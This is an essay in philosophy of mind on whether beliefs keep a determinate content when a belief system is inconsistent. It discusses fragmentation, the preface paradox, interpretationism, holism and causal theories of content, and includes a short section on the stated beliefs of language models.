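# Whether single beliefs can have determinate content in an inconsistent system

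## Beliefs, their content, and the problem of inconsistency

Most people hold some beliefs that cannot all be true together, and most large stores of information contain conflicting claims. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about whether a single belief can still have a definite content when it conflicts with others, or whether the inconsistency leaves no fact about what the person believes.

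Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a case in which someone asks Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says she doesn't know. But when asked whether the name was Gretl, she readily says yes. Both questions call for the same piece of information. If Lucille already believed that the name was Gretl before anyone asked, her first answer is hard to explain, and if she had no view, her second is.

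"Lucille believes that the youngest child's name was Gretl" is a belief attribution, a claim that a person or system believes some particular thing. The content of a belief is what the believer takes the world to be like in holding it, and so what would make the belief true. Content is determinate when the facts settle what is believed, or at least narrow it to a small range of answers. It can be determinate even if nobody finds out what it is, as when someone dies without revealing an opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, who both tie belief to the interpretation of behaviour, accept that incompatible interpretations of a person sometimes do equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which of them is right.

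Lucille's two answers conflict over what she knows, but they don't contradict each other about the film. For a real contradiction Egan turns to the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed three things about Princeton: that the train tracks ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. Any two of these can be true together, which makes the set pairwise consistent. All three cannot, so the set lacks joint consistency. Many philosophers model the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which the belief is true, and in those terms the difference is easy to write down. Let *T*, *S* and *P* be the sets of worlds that fit Lewis's beliefs about the tracks, the street and their being parallel:

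$$T\cap S\neq\varnothing,\quad T\cap P\neq\varnothing,\quad S\cap P\neq\varnothing,\quad\text{but}\quad T\cap S\cap P=\varnothing.$$

Even subsets much larger than pairs can be consistent when the whole set of beliefs is not. Suppose an author has carefully researched a long book and believes every claim in it, but also believes that at least one of the claims is false, because long books usually contain errors. Logicians call this the paradox of the preface. If the claims are independent, dropping any single belief from the author's set leaves beliefs that could all be true, so checking them two or ten at a time would reveal no inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) treats the preface as a case in which a rational person holds inconsistent beliefs.

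Lewis also got around Princeton without confusion. Egan describes how he would act on such beliefs. Asked which way is north, Lewis would point at right angles to the street when on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when on the train. Each habit fits a possible layout of the town, but the two layouts are different. Egan proposes that Lewis has two consistent pictures of Princeton, one with street and tracks both running north–south and one with both running east–west, and that he uses one or the other depending on where he is. Each picture is a fragment, which is a part of a belief state that is consistent in itself and guides behaviour in some conditions but not in others.

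### Content, attitude and bearer

Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude to a proposition. The standard form for reporting such an attitude is "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence giving the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". A doubt about what somebody believes can concern any of the form's three parts.

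We can be sure that someone believes something and still be unsure exactly what she believes. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor", and takes it to be true, before she has much idea of what a doctor is. Robert Stalnaker, who develops this example from Dennett, says that she can rule out some of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor but cannot yet rule out others. She might exclude his being a bus driver, for example, but not his being a nurse. On his account, she "half" believes the proposition because she excludes only some of these possibilities, not because she is unsure.

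In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes a case where only the attitude is unsettled. A man sincerely asserts that all the races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as though his own were superior. The meaning of his assertion and his identity are both clear, but Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say that the man believes what he asserts, and isn't quite right to say that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between".

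The bearer of a belief is whoever or whatever the belief is attributed to, and this too can be unclear even when the rest of the attribution is settled. For example, a firm's annual report might state that its reserves will cover its debts. The claim is clear, and the firm relies on it when borrowing and hiring, so someone or something there evidently believes it. But the believer could be the firm, the board that approved the report, or the accountant who did the calculation, and their beliefs may differ as soon as the accountant changes her mind.

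An answer to one of these questions rarely answers the others. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) invite readers who would reserve the word "belief" for more respectable states to read "information" instead, since a mind that processes stored information has to organise it somehow, whatever one calls it. Similarly, someone who decided that Lewis's views about Princeton did not qualify as beliefs would still have to say what they represented, and the views would still conflict.

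### Why a contradiction looks dangerous

In classical logic, the standard system, a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this principle explosion. For instance, "the tracks run north–south" and its negation together imply "Princeton is in France". Priest (2005) gives the short argument for explosion in *Paraconsistent Logics*.

1. Not-A. So: not-A or B.
2. A.
3. So: B.

The first line relies on the rule that a true statement remains true when one adds "or" and another statement. The last relies on disjunctive syllogism, the rule that if at least one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second is true. Since A is true, not-A is false, so B must be true. The argument uses no facts about France, so the same reasoning would also prove "Princeton is not in France."

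Lewis believed that the street ran east–west, that the tracks ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. He never told himself that the tracks did not run north–south, but this follows from the first and third beliefs, given some geometry that he surely also believed. Any two of the three beliefs are consistent, but with that geometry all three imply both that the tracks ran north–south and that they did not.

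William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed its conclusion. In the late fifteenth century, the Cologne School rejected disjunctive syllogism to block the argument's last step.

Explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails everything, has consequences for what people believe only given a further assumption. Formal theories of belief commonly provide one. Most models of how beliefs change represent a believer by a set of sentences and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, usually take the set to be closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains everything that follows from it. Given closure and explosion, a person with one contradiction anywhere in her beliefs believes everything. All inconsistent people would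 then have exactly the same beliefs, and it would be true but uninformative to say that one of them believed Princeton to be in France.

People plainly aren't like this. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom had electrons orbiting the nucleus without radiating energy, but it also incorporated Maxwell's equations, which imply that an electron accelerating in orbit must radiate. Physicists could see the inconsistency, yet they still drew some conclusions about electrons and not others. So something in the reasoning above is false of actual believers, and there are at least three candidates.

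Closure is the most obvious assumption to doubt, since people often fail to draw even easy conclusions. A friend of Egan's was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power went out. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. The friend knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, but did not conclude that the computer wouldn't work until it failed to turn on. If closure can fail with two such simple premises, it is no surprise that someone can hold three jointly inconsistent beliefs without believing everything.

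Another response is to question explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything. Paraconsistent logics reject this principle, and one practical reason for using them comes from databases. Large databases often hold conflicting entries, because of typing errors or because the data came from several sources, and no general procedure is guaranteed to find every contradiction. A program that reasoned classically from those entries could return any answer to any query. Using a paraconsistent logic to avoid this does not require believing that both conflicting entries are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the use of such a logic from dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true.

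Egan thinks that neither repair goes far enough, because both assume that all of a person's beliefs work together as a single set. Even if we drop closure and explosion and credit Lewis with one set containing all three of his beliefs about Princeton, we still can't explain why he points one way on the street and another on the train, since the same set is supposed to produce both gestures. It is also hard to say how someone acting on the whole set would try to get to the station, since he would believe that the town was geometrically impossible. Egan seems right about explaining behaviour, but his argument leaves open whether "north" means the same thing in both of Lewis's pictures. That is a question about content, and we can't settle it by choosing a different logic.

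### How much of the system fixes the content

The derivation is less of a threat than it first appears, because it needs an assumption about believers that is false even in easy cases. A more difficult problem concerns content directly. If what a belief is about depends on how its owner reasons with it, someone who reasons in conflicting ways may have no single thing in mind. How serious this is depends on how much of the system determines the content of one belief, and there are three well-known views on that. The definitions below follow Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, and the fish example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

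Holism is the view that a belief's content depends on its place in the whole system of beliefs. If Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too and Sanjay does not, a holist will say that their beliefs about salmon differ subtly in content.

Atomism is the view that a belief's content does not depend on the believer's other beliefs. According to atomists, Ani and Sanjay believe exactly the same thing about salmon. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, was willing to accept that a mind could have just one belief.

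Molecularism is the view that a belief's content depends on its relations to a small set of other beliefs. A molecularist might say that nobody can have beliefs about chasing without connecting it to trying to catch something, but that opinions about who chases whom can vary freely.

These views treat Lewis's case differently. An atomist can say that his belief about Nassau Street has its content regardless of his confusion about the railway. A holist cannot isolate the confusion in this way, and this is the starting point of the holist argument that an inconsistent system has no determinate beliefs. For a molecularist, it matters which beliefs conflict. Lewis's belief that the street and the tracks are parallel is an ordinary opinion about Princeton, and he could give it up without changing what he means by "east". If he had denied that east is at right angles to north, one might reasonably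 wonder whether he was thinking about compass directions.

### Why the question arises for language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text in reply to text, and much of its output has the form of assertions. A stated belief is a claim that a model presents as true in its output, whether or not the model believes it. Stated beliefs can conflict, just as Lucille's answers do. A model may fail to give a fact when asked an open question, then immediately affirm it when asked a yes-or-no question.

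Nobody can check a model's answers to every question. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words, and even if nearly all of those are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible questions to ask. Nobody can check all of a person's beliefs either, since anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes, in some sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. But a model is much easier to sample than a person. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times, in different wordings, each time in a new conversation that retains nothing of the last. They can't do that with Lucille, because she will remember the name Gretl once she has heard it.

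The value of such a sample depends partly on the three questions above. A string of answers might leave it unclear what the model's words mean, whether the model believes them, or whether the believer is the model, a single conversation or a persona that the model has adopted. The sample's value also depends on which account of content is right. If atomism is true, conflicting answers about other subjects don't affect the content of a given answer, but under holism they might. A theory often associated with language models identifies a word's meaning with its pattern of occurrence across a whole body of text, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists that theory among the ways philosophers arrive at holism.

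## The argument that an inconsistent system has no determinate beliefs

Nobody can observe a belief directly. We work out what people believe from what they say and do, and some philosophers think that having a belief amounts to being open to this kind of interpretation. Their view, interpretationism, is that a system believes whatever the best rational interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. If they are right, there is a short route from inconsistency to the loss of determinate content:

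1. The best interpretation of the whole system fixes the content of its beliefs.
2. The best interpretation must make the system rational, and so consistent.
3. If a system is inconsistent, either no interpretation does this or several do it equally well.
4. So the beliefs of an inconsistent system have no determinate content.

The premises come from W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, although none of them drew the conclusion this bluntly. Davidson and Dennett both allowed some inconsistency.

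### Where the premises come from

Dennett gives the clearest version of premise (1), that the best interpretation fixes content. *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by crediting them with beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. To use the strategy on a chess computer, we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict the move that would serve those wants. We say, for example, that it won't take our knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. Dennett regards such beliefs as objective, but he thinks that we can discern them only by using the strategy and confirm them only by its success.

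The interpretation has to cover a whole system because we can predict almost nothing from a single belief. A man who believes it is raining will take his umbrella only if he wants to stay dry, thinks the umbrella works, remembers where he left it, and so on. Quine made a parallel claim about scientific statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science".

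The usual starting point for premise (2), that the best interpretation makes the system rational and consistent, is Quine's linguist, who has to translate an unfamiliar language using only its speakers' behaviour. Quine thought that a good translation would preserve the laws of logic, and that we follow the same policy with speakers of our own language. When a friend answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that she takes the question one way in saying yes and another way in saying no, rather than that she affirms and denies the same thing. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, sets this passage beside one in which Davidson describes logic as a grid that the interpreter fits onto a new language all at once. Dennett likewise begins by assuming that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never believe a contradictory pair, and then weakens these assumptions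 as circumstances require.

Davidson called this policy charity. An interpreter must take the subject to act for reasons, to have reasons that fit her beliefs, and to be right about most things. Davidson held that we have no conception of determinate thought apart from the kind that charity lets us interpret. O'Brien stresses that Davidson did not mean charity as a technique for discovering thoughts that would be determinate without it.

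Davidson held that an interpreter must assume truth as well as consistency, because too much error blurs what a belief is about. Dennett tells of a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds, and who swore when the biologist said no. One mistake like this is just about credible. But if the man had also said that rabbits had feathers, nested in trees and lived on worms, it would eventually be more sensible to think that he had the wrong word than that he had so many false opinions about rabbits. Davidson similarly questioned whether we can be certain that ancient people who thought the earth was flat were thinking about the earth, if they knew nothing of its place among the planets or its path around the sun. This doubt seems too quick, since they had direct contact with the earth. Still, a false belief does seem to need some true ones around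 it. In another of Dennett's examples, someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool is right about being in a bar and about where the stool is.

Contradictions cause a further problem for interpreters, which supports the first half of premise (3). A woman's belief that it will rain shows in her behaviour, for instance when she packs a coat. If she also believes that it won't rain, it is unclear how either belief could show unambiguously in what she does. Dennett once put the difficulty more strongly, in a passage that appears in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s). When a man contradicts himself, we can either insist that he is rational and refuse to take him at his word, or take him at his word and credit him with irrational beliefs. Dennett thought neither choice was stable and that there was "no coherent intentional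 description of such an impasse". As for the second half of the premise, that several interpretations may do equally well, Stich reports in a review that Dennett considers it a philosopher's myth that each belief has a single, precise content.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich thinks Dennett is wrong about how we treat people's mistakes. Suppose a neighbourhood boy sells Stich some lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich concludes that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. This explanation is ordinary and coherent, as is saying that a man has miscalculated the balance in his checking account.

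In a 1987 passage that O'Brien quotes, Dennett says of such cases that no account of a mistake in terms of beliefs and desires "will make sense completely". At some point the account has to allow for "the sheer senselessness of the transition in error". On this view no attribution of beliefs fits the boy exactly. If he knows what the customer paid, knows the price and can subtract, he ought to believe that he owes two cents more. We could treat his behaviour as rational by denying that he has one of those beliefs, but that would misdescribe him, because he would correct himself as soon as someone asked him to count again.

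Dennett is right about the transition, since the boy had no reason for arriving at that figure. It doesn't follow that the beliefs on either side of the slip are indeterminate. He believes that the customer has given him a quarter and that some change is due, and without those beliefs we couldn't explain why he reached for the coins. We have no rational explanation of how he got from there to the wrong amount, but we can still know what he believed when he began.

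Stich sees two lines that Dennett could take about such cases. On the hard line, perfect rationality is part of what belief is, and we give up talk of belief wherever people fall short of it. We could then no longer say that an astronaut set his controls wrongly because he forgot to allow for a nearby asteroid, and psychologists' research on reasoning errors would be incoherent. On the soft line, there can be imperfect believers with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and we find out by observation which kind a given person is.

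Dennett was uneasy about the soft line. He wrote that fixing a permissible level of error would be like adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. But we don't need such a rule to describe an illegal move. If a player moves a rook diagonally, we can say which piece he moved, where it went and that the move was illegal.

Stich would drop the ideal of perfect rationality altogether. He thinks we measure other people's beliefs against our own, so that to say someone believes it is raining is to say he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining" sincerely. Mistakes therefore make beliefs hard to ascribe only when we can't imagine making them ourselves. Stich contrasts two factory workers. Oscar, an engineer, fails to see that his data imply a dangerous condition, which nobody could have seen until a mathematician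 proved a new theorem six months after the explosion. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees the light, but he doesn't order an evacuation, and says it just never occurred to him. Neither man is perfectly rational, but only Otto's failure makes us look for a hidden motive or doubt that he ever learned the instruction. Stich adds that Quine's policy was aimed at obvious inconsistency like Otto's, so it supports premise (2) less than Dennett supposed.

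### Whether each belief depends on all the others

Premise (1), that the best interpretation of the whole system fixes content, has a modest reading and a strong one. On the modest reading, we should judge an interpretation by how well it accounts for everything the system does. On the strong reading, the content of each belief depends on the content of every other. Ludwig (1993) argues in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* that the strong reading is self-contradictory.

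Ludwig takes content holism to involve the claims that any believer has many different beliefs and that each belief has its content partly because all the others have theirs. The second claim implies that changing one belief changes the content of all the others. Someone who believes that salmon are fish could not learn that whales are mammals and still believe what she did about salmon.

The contradiction appears when we try to count her beliefs. Ordinarily, we say that she has two beliefs rather than one if she could have had at least one of them without the other:

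$$B_1\neq B_2\iff \Diamond(\text{has }B_1\text{ without }B_2)\ \text{ or }\ \Diamond(\text{has }B_2\text{ without }B_1),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that she". The test allows for dependence in one direction. Perhaps nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that it is an animal, but people can certainly believe that something is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe, so these are two beliefs. Under content holism, however, the dependence always runs both ways. Whichever two of her beliefs we pick, she could not have had either without the other, so by the test they are the same belief. She therefore has only one belief, and the holist said that she had many.

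A holist might count beliefs another way, perhaps as nodes in a network, each of which gets its content from its links to the rest. Ludwig asks what makes the nodes distinct. If it is their roles in reasoning, then the role of the belief that it is raining must differ from the role of the belief that it is snowing, and a theory that captured all such differences would bring back the original test. If nodes instead differ as written sentences do, Ludwig replies that whether two marks count as the same sentence depends on how somebody chooses to classify them, so this can't be what makes two beliefs different. He admits that this argument is only a sketch, and it is the least convincing part of the paper. Someone who thinks that the brain stores beliefs as physically separate items could count the items first and ask about their contents afterwards.

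Strong holism would still be unattractive even with that escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong holism makes it hard to see how anyone could change her mind about a single proposition. It would also rule out the usual way of repairing an inconsistency. If Lewis gave up his belief that the street and the tracks in Princeton were parallel, he could not keep his other two beliefs about the town, because their contents would change too.

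Ludwig does not object to the modest reading. He says that judging interpretations as wholes does not count as holism in his sense, because we judge every theory that way, including theories of comets, and nobody infers that each comet is what it is because of all the others. He also doubts that anyone, Davidson included, seriously held the extreme view. The encyclopedia draws a related distinction, noting that the facts that determine what our words mean could all be interconnected without the meanings themselves changing together. Similarly, an election result depends on all the votes, yet changing one vote rarely alters it. So Ludwig's argument does not refute premise (1) in its modest form, but in that form a contradiction in someone's beliefs about railways need not affect what they believe about salmon.

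### The author who expects mistakes

Premise (2) moves from "rational" to "consistent" with the words "and so". The paradox of the preface, which David Makinson published in 1965, is an attack on that step. In the version that Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, discusses, the author who believes every claim in her book, and also that at least one of them is false, is a historian called Anna. If the claims in the book are $p_1$ to $p_n$, her beliefs are

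$$p_1,\quad p_2,\quad \dots,\quad p_n,\quad \neg(p_1\wedge p_2\wedge\dots\wedge p_n),$$

and they cannot all be true.

She still seems rational, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. The probability that the whole book is correct is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. Each claim in the text is therefore very likely to be true, and so is the preface's claim that the book contains a mistake, at about 95 per cent. Anna could make her beliefs consistent by denying that the book contains any mistakes, but that would be overconfident.

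Lai thinks that no rational beliefs are inconsistent in this case. Either Anna's beliefs form a unified system, which guides everything she does, or they are divided into fragments, as Egan thinks Lewis's were. If they are divided, Lai argues, we have no grounds for calling her inconsistent, because the rule that a belief system should be consistent presupposes a unified system and so doesn't apply to her. If they are unified, she has perfect access to all her claims and her reasons for them, so she isn't justified in believing that one of the claims is false. Lai compares an author whose book makes only two assertions. If he had both vividly in mind, along with their justifications, it would be absurd for him to add a preface admitting to an error.

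One might object that Anna could still have missed some evidence. Lai answers that if we had to take account of such possibilities, we could not rationally believe that the furniture is still in a room we have just left, since an extremely skilled thief might have taken it.

Neither half of this reply seems right. If the rule doesn't apply to Anna, she does nothing wrong in breaking it, but her claims still can't all be true, however her mind is organised. The two-assertion book is persuasive only because it is so short. With the same 99 per cent chance for each claim, the probability that it contains an error is about 2 per cent. Perfect recall wouldn't reduce the 95 per cent chance of an error in the longer book, because some of Anna's evidence might be misleading even if she remembered all of it. A small doubt about each claim doesn't make it irrational to believe that claim, or to believe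 in the furniture, but over 300 claims the small doubts add up.

Even if Lai were right, that would give the holist argument little support. He disputes whether Anna's beliefs are rational and whether a norm of consistency applies to them, but he never suggests that it is unclear what she believes. He could hardly argue that the claim in her preface was unjustified if nobody could tell what it was.

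### The least irrational interpretation

Part of premise (3) is trivial, since no interpretation can credit someone with inconsistent beliefs and also make her perfectly consistent. What follows from this depends on whether consistency is a condition that every interpretation has to meet or a merit that makes one interpretation better than another. If no interpretation makes a person perfectly consistent, then treating consistency as a condition rules out all of them, while treating it as a merit still allows us to choose the most consistent one.

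More exactly, let $c(I)$ be the amount of irrationality that an interpretation $I$ attributes to someone, and let $m(I)$ measure how badly it matches her behaviour. If we demand perfect consistency, we can accept only interpretations that attribute no inconsistency, and for some people none of these may match their behaviour even roughly. If we instead prefer the least irrational interpretation, we choose one with the lowest total, $c(I)+m(I)$, and there is always at least one as long as there are finitely many candidates. We include $m(I)$ because we could otherwise interpret anybody as perfectly rational by crediting her with two or three harmless beliefs and ignoring most of what she does.

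Much of what Quine, Davidson and Dennett wrote fits the preference better than the demand. Quine's maxim that a speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation" is a comparison of likelihoods. Dennett starts from perfect rationality, then revises downward. Davidson, as O'Brien reports, accepts that people can have contradictory beliefs provided that most of their beliefs are not contradictory, they are not aware of both sides of a contradiction at once, and they can recover from it.

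O'Brien thinks even these conditions are too strong. He imagines a city called Gullible, where distrusting anyone's word counts as a serious moral failing and people believe whatever they are told. Mischievous tourists have told them falsehoods, so the citizens now believe both that the world is round, from their own investigations, and that it is flat, because the tourists said so. They argue passionately that meat is murder but eat steak tartare when they dine with the tourists. Such contradictions are everywhere in Gullible, so an interpreter who began by assuming consistency would make little progress. O'Brien maintains that we can still understand the citizens, because different parts of their behaviour reveal the two sides of each contradiction and their moral code explains why they accept both.

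The example works better against Davidson's demand for recovery than against his demand for a consistent background. The citizens might well live with their contradictions indefinitely. But we recognise the diner's conflict over meat only because he has no such conflict about what steak is, where he is sitting or what a fork is for. (He may not even believe that eating meat is permissible, since people often do things they think are wrong.) If he were as divided about forks and chairs as he is about meat, we could infer nothing about his beliefs from his dinner. O'Brien concedes something similar when he says interpretation might fail if the citizens became too indecisive to act.

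### What tied interpretations share

Sometimes several interpretations tie for least irrational. Suppose Ben is giving a party next week at his flat, at seven o'clock. He tells one friend that it is on Tuesday and another that it is on the 14th. He tells a third friend, while discussing something else, that the 14th is a Wednesday. Like Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, any two of these remarks can be true together, but all three cannot. We can interpret Ben as consistent by treating any one of the three remarks as a slip. Suppose also that the three resulting interpretations fit everything he says and does equally well.

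| Does Ben believe that ... | "The 14th" was the slip | "Tuesday" was the slip | "The 14th is a Wednesday" was the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| the party is at his flat at seven? | yes | yes | yes |
| the party is on Tuesday? | yes | no | yes |
| the party is on the 14th? | no | yes | yes |
| the 14th is a Wednesday? | yes | yes | no |
| the party is on the 13th or the 14th? | yes | yes | yes |

If nothing about Ben breaks the tie, there is no fact about which day he believes the party is on. But on all three interpretations he believes it is at his flat at seven, so the tie gives us no reason to doubt that he believes this. On all three he also believes it is on the 13th or the 14th, which rules out Friday.

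The same holds for any set of tied interpretations that are each consistent. Let $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ be the sets of possible worlds that fit Ben's beliefs on the three interpretations. An interpretation credits him with believing $p$ when $p$ is true in every world in its set, so all three do so exactly when

$$W_1\cup W_2\cup W_3\subseteq p.$$

The beliefs that the interpretations share are all true in every world in $W_1$, so they are consistent with one another, although Ben's remarks are not. On each interpretation Ben is sure of the day, so he is not merely undecided between two dates. The facts don't settle which day he is sure of.

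Many interpretations can tie and still agree on most of what someone believes. If Ben had ten separate muddles like this one, each with two equally good resolutions, $2^{10}=1{,}024$ interpretations would tie, and all of them would agree about everything outside the muddles.

An extreme holist of the kind Ludwig describes would not accept any of this. On that view, interpretations that disagree about the day must also give Ben different beliefs about everything else, and the rows of the table where they seem to agree look alike only because we used the same words. So the argument needs the strong form of premise (1) to get from tied interpretations to the conclusion that Ben has no determinate beliefs. Ludwig argues that this form is contradictory and doubts that anyone has seriously held it.

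### Where content does give out

Part of the argument's conclusion is still true. An inconsistent person's beliefs may have no determinate content at the point of conflict, as with Ben's belief about the day. The indeterminacy is worse if the tied interpretations differ about what the person is talking about. Suppose that on one interpretation the man in the bar means rabbits by "rabbits", on another he means pheasants, and on a third he means some kind of owl. All three might attribute to him the belief that a certain sort of animal is a bird, but no belief about rabbits is common to all three.

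A whole system could also lack determinate content if its behaviour were so disordered that every interpretation failed. Most critics of perfect rationality accept this. Stich says that we have no comfortable way of ascribing content to someone whose patterns of inference differ greatly from our own. Christopher Cherniak thinks that rational people need to eliminate only some of their inconsistencies, but he holds that attributing beliefs to a system would be useless for prediction if it could contain unlimited inconsistencies. O'Brien disagrees with Cherniak about consistency as such, but he still requires other people's thinking to be enough like ours that we can imagine thinking as they do. None of them would infer from a single contradiction, or even a few hundred, that someone has no determinate beliefs.

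How much a contradiction matters therefore depends on where it is as well as on how many others there are. Friends who had heard only Ben's remark about Tuesday would have been confident about which day he had in mind, and what he said to the others would have shown that they were too confident. But nothing he said about the date gives them reason to reconsider where he thinks the party is. On the modest form of premise (1), all his remarks count alike as evidence for or against an interpretation of the whole, which doesn't explain why some bear on one belief and not on another.

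## How relations to a few things could fix what a belief is about

Ben's confusion about the date doesn't seem to affect what he believes about the place, perhaps because the two beliefs get their content from different things. Some connection between Ben and his flat may be enough to give him a belief about the flat, and that connection doesn't involve the calendar. Atomists look for such connections in the outside world, while molecularists look among a handful of other beliefs. Mild holists think content depends on everything a person believes but rarely changes when one belief does.

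### Causes and functions

Jerry Fodor's atomism, as Stainton and Viger (2000) quote it, is the view that meeting the conditions for having one concept never requires meeting the conditions for having any other. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor says that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs "as such". He rejects the more common idea that it consists in telling dogs from other things, or in accepting certain inferences about them. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor was hostile to holism because he thought it threatened the laws of psychology and opened the way to relativism.

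An atomist still has to say what makes a thought a thought about dogs, and the usual answer is that dogs cause it. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper helped to start the modern debate, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that causal theories extend this idea to the mind. On these theories, something in the head represents dogs because dogs cause it in the right way, and most of the work on them is on specifying the right way.

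Fred Dretske gave an exact version of this idea in 1981. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance III*, summarizes it in two claims. A state *M* carries the information that *p* when the probability of *p*, given *M*, is 1. The content of *M* is the most specific information that it carries. A state that carries the information that there is a horse in the field also carries the information that there is an animal in the field, but its content is that there is a horse, because that is more specific.

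If a theory like this is right, inconsistency doesn't stop beliefs from having determinate content. Lewis could have beliefs about Nassau Street because the street had affected him in the right way, whatever he thought about the railway. Even someone who believed both that there was a horse in the barn and that there wasn't would be thinking about horses in both beliefs.

Other beliefs can still matter indirectly, because they are often part of the causal route from a thing to thoughts about it. Protons make physicists think "proton" only because the physicists have a theory about what their instruments do. Fodor answers that the route is irrelevant as long as the thoughts reliably track protons. A physicist with inconsistent beliefs about a detector could therefore still have the concept of a proton, unless those beliefs stopped the tracking, for example by leading her to record protons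 at random.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The trouble with causal theories is that the wrong things also cause our thoughts. Imagine a farmer who has a mental state *H* whenever he takes himself to see a horse. In 98 cases out of 100 there is a horse, and in the other two there is a cow on a dark night. Then

$$P(\text{horse}\mid H)=0.98,\qquad P(\text{horse or cow}\mid H)=1.$$

By Dretske's condition, *H* carries only the information that there is a horse or a cow, so the farmer is right even when he is looking at a cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives *H* the content "horse or cow" where we wanted "horse". Loosening the condition to allow any reliable cause doesn't help, since cows on dark nights are reliable causes too. The problem can also arise without a mistake. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that thinking about horses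 can lead someone to think about cows, even when no cow is nearby.

The problem is especially serious for anyone who hopes to use a causal theory to explain inconsistent beliefs. At least one belief in an inconsistent set must be false, so a theory that reinterprets every error as a truth can't allow for inconsistency either. It would give Lewis's beliefs about Princeton determinate content by implying that they never conflicted.

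One solution is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. But even in perfect light, a horse affects the farmer by way of an image on his retina, so it is unclear why *H* means "horse" and not "horse-shaped image". Fodor also asked why *H*, if it means "horse" in good light, should mean the same in the dark. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call the task of dealing with both wrong causes, such as the cow, and intermediate ones, such as the image, the hard problem. They examine eight theories that rely only on probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them.

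Teleological theories, which David Papineau and Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, appeal to function instead. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped our ancestors survive, and it keeps that function even when it fails. Similarly, a mental state may mean "horse" because natural selection or learning favoured the mechanism that produces it because that mechanism responded to horses. If a cow sets it off, the mechanism has failed to do its job, but the state still means "horse". The simple causal theory didn't allow for this kind of error.

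But functions can be less definite than contents. A frog snaps at small dark things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Selection may have favoured its visual system for detecting flies or for detecting black dots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the second possibility as a troubling rival, since snapping at black dots would have fed the frog just as well. Boghossian thinks that facts about function become indeterminate exactly where the disjunction problem arises. He adds that selection may sometimes favour mechanisms that hide the truth, and that a thought about horses can prompt one about cows without anything malfunctioning.

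Boghossian considers these objections close to decisive, and they do seem decisive if a theory has to pick out a single content. But "fly" and "small dark thing" are a narrow range of answers, and neither would let us say that the frog was thinking about herons. That would be determinate enough for many purposes, but not for the farmer, who can certainly have a thought whose content is "horse" rather than "horse or cow".

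Fodor's own solution is that the farmer's state *H* means "horse" because its causal link with cows depends on its link with horses, and not the other way round. If horses didn't cause *H*, a cow that looked like a horse in the dark wouldn't either. But if the farmer learned to recognise cows at night, they would stop causing *H*, while horses would still cause it.

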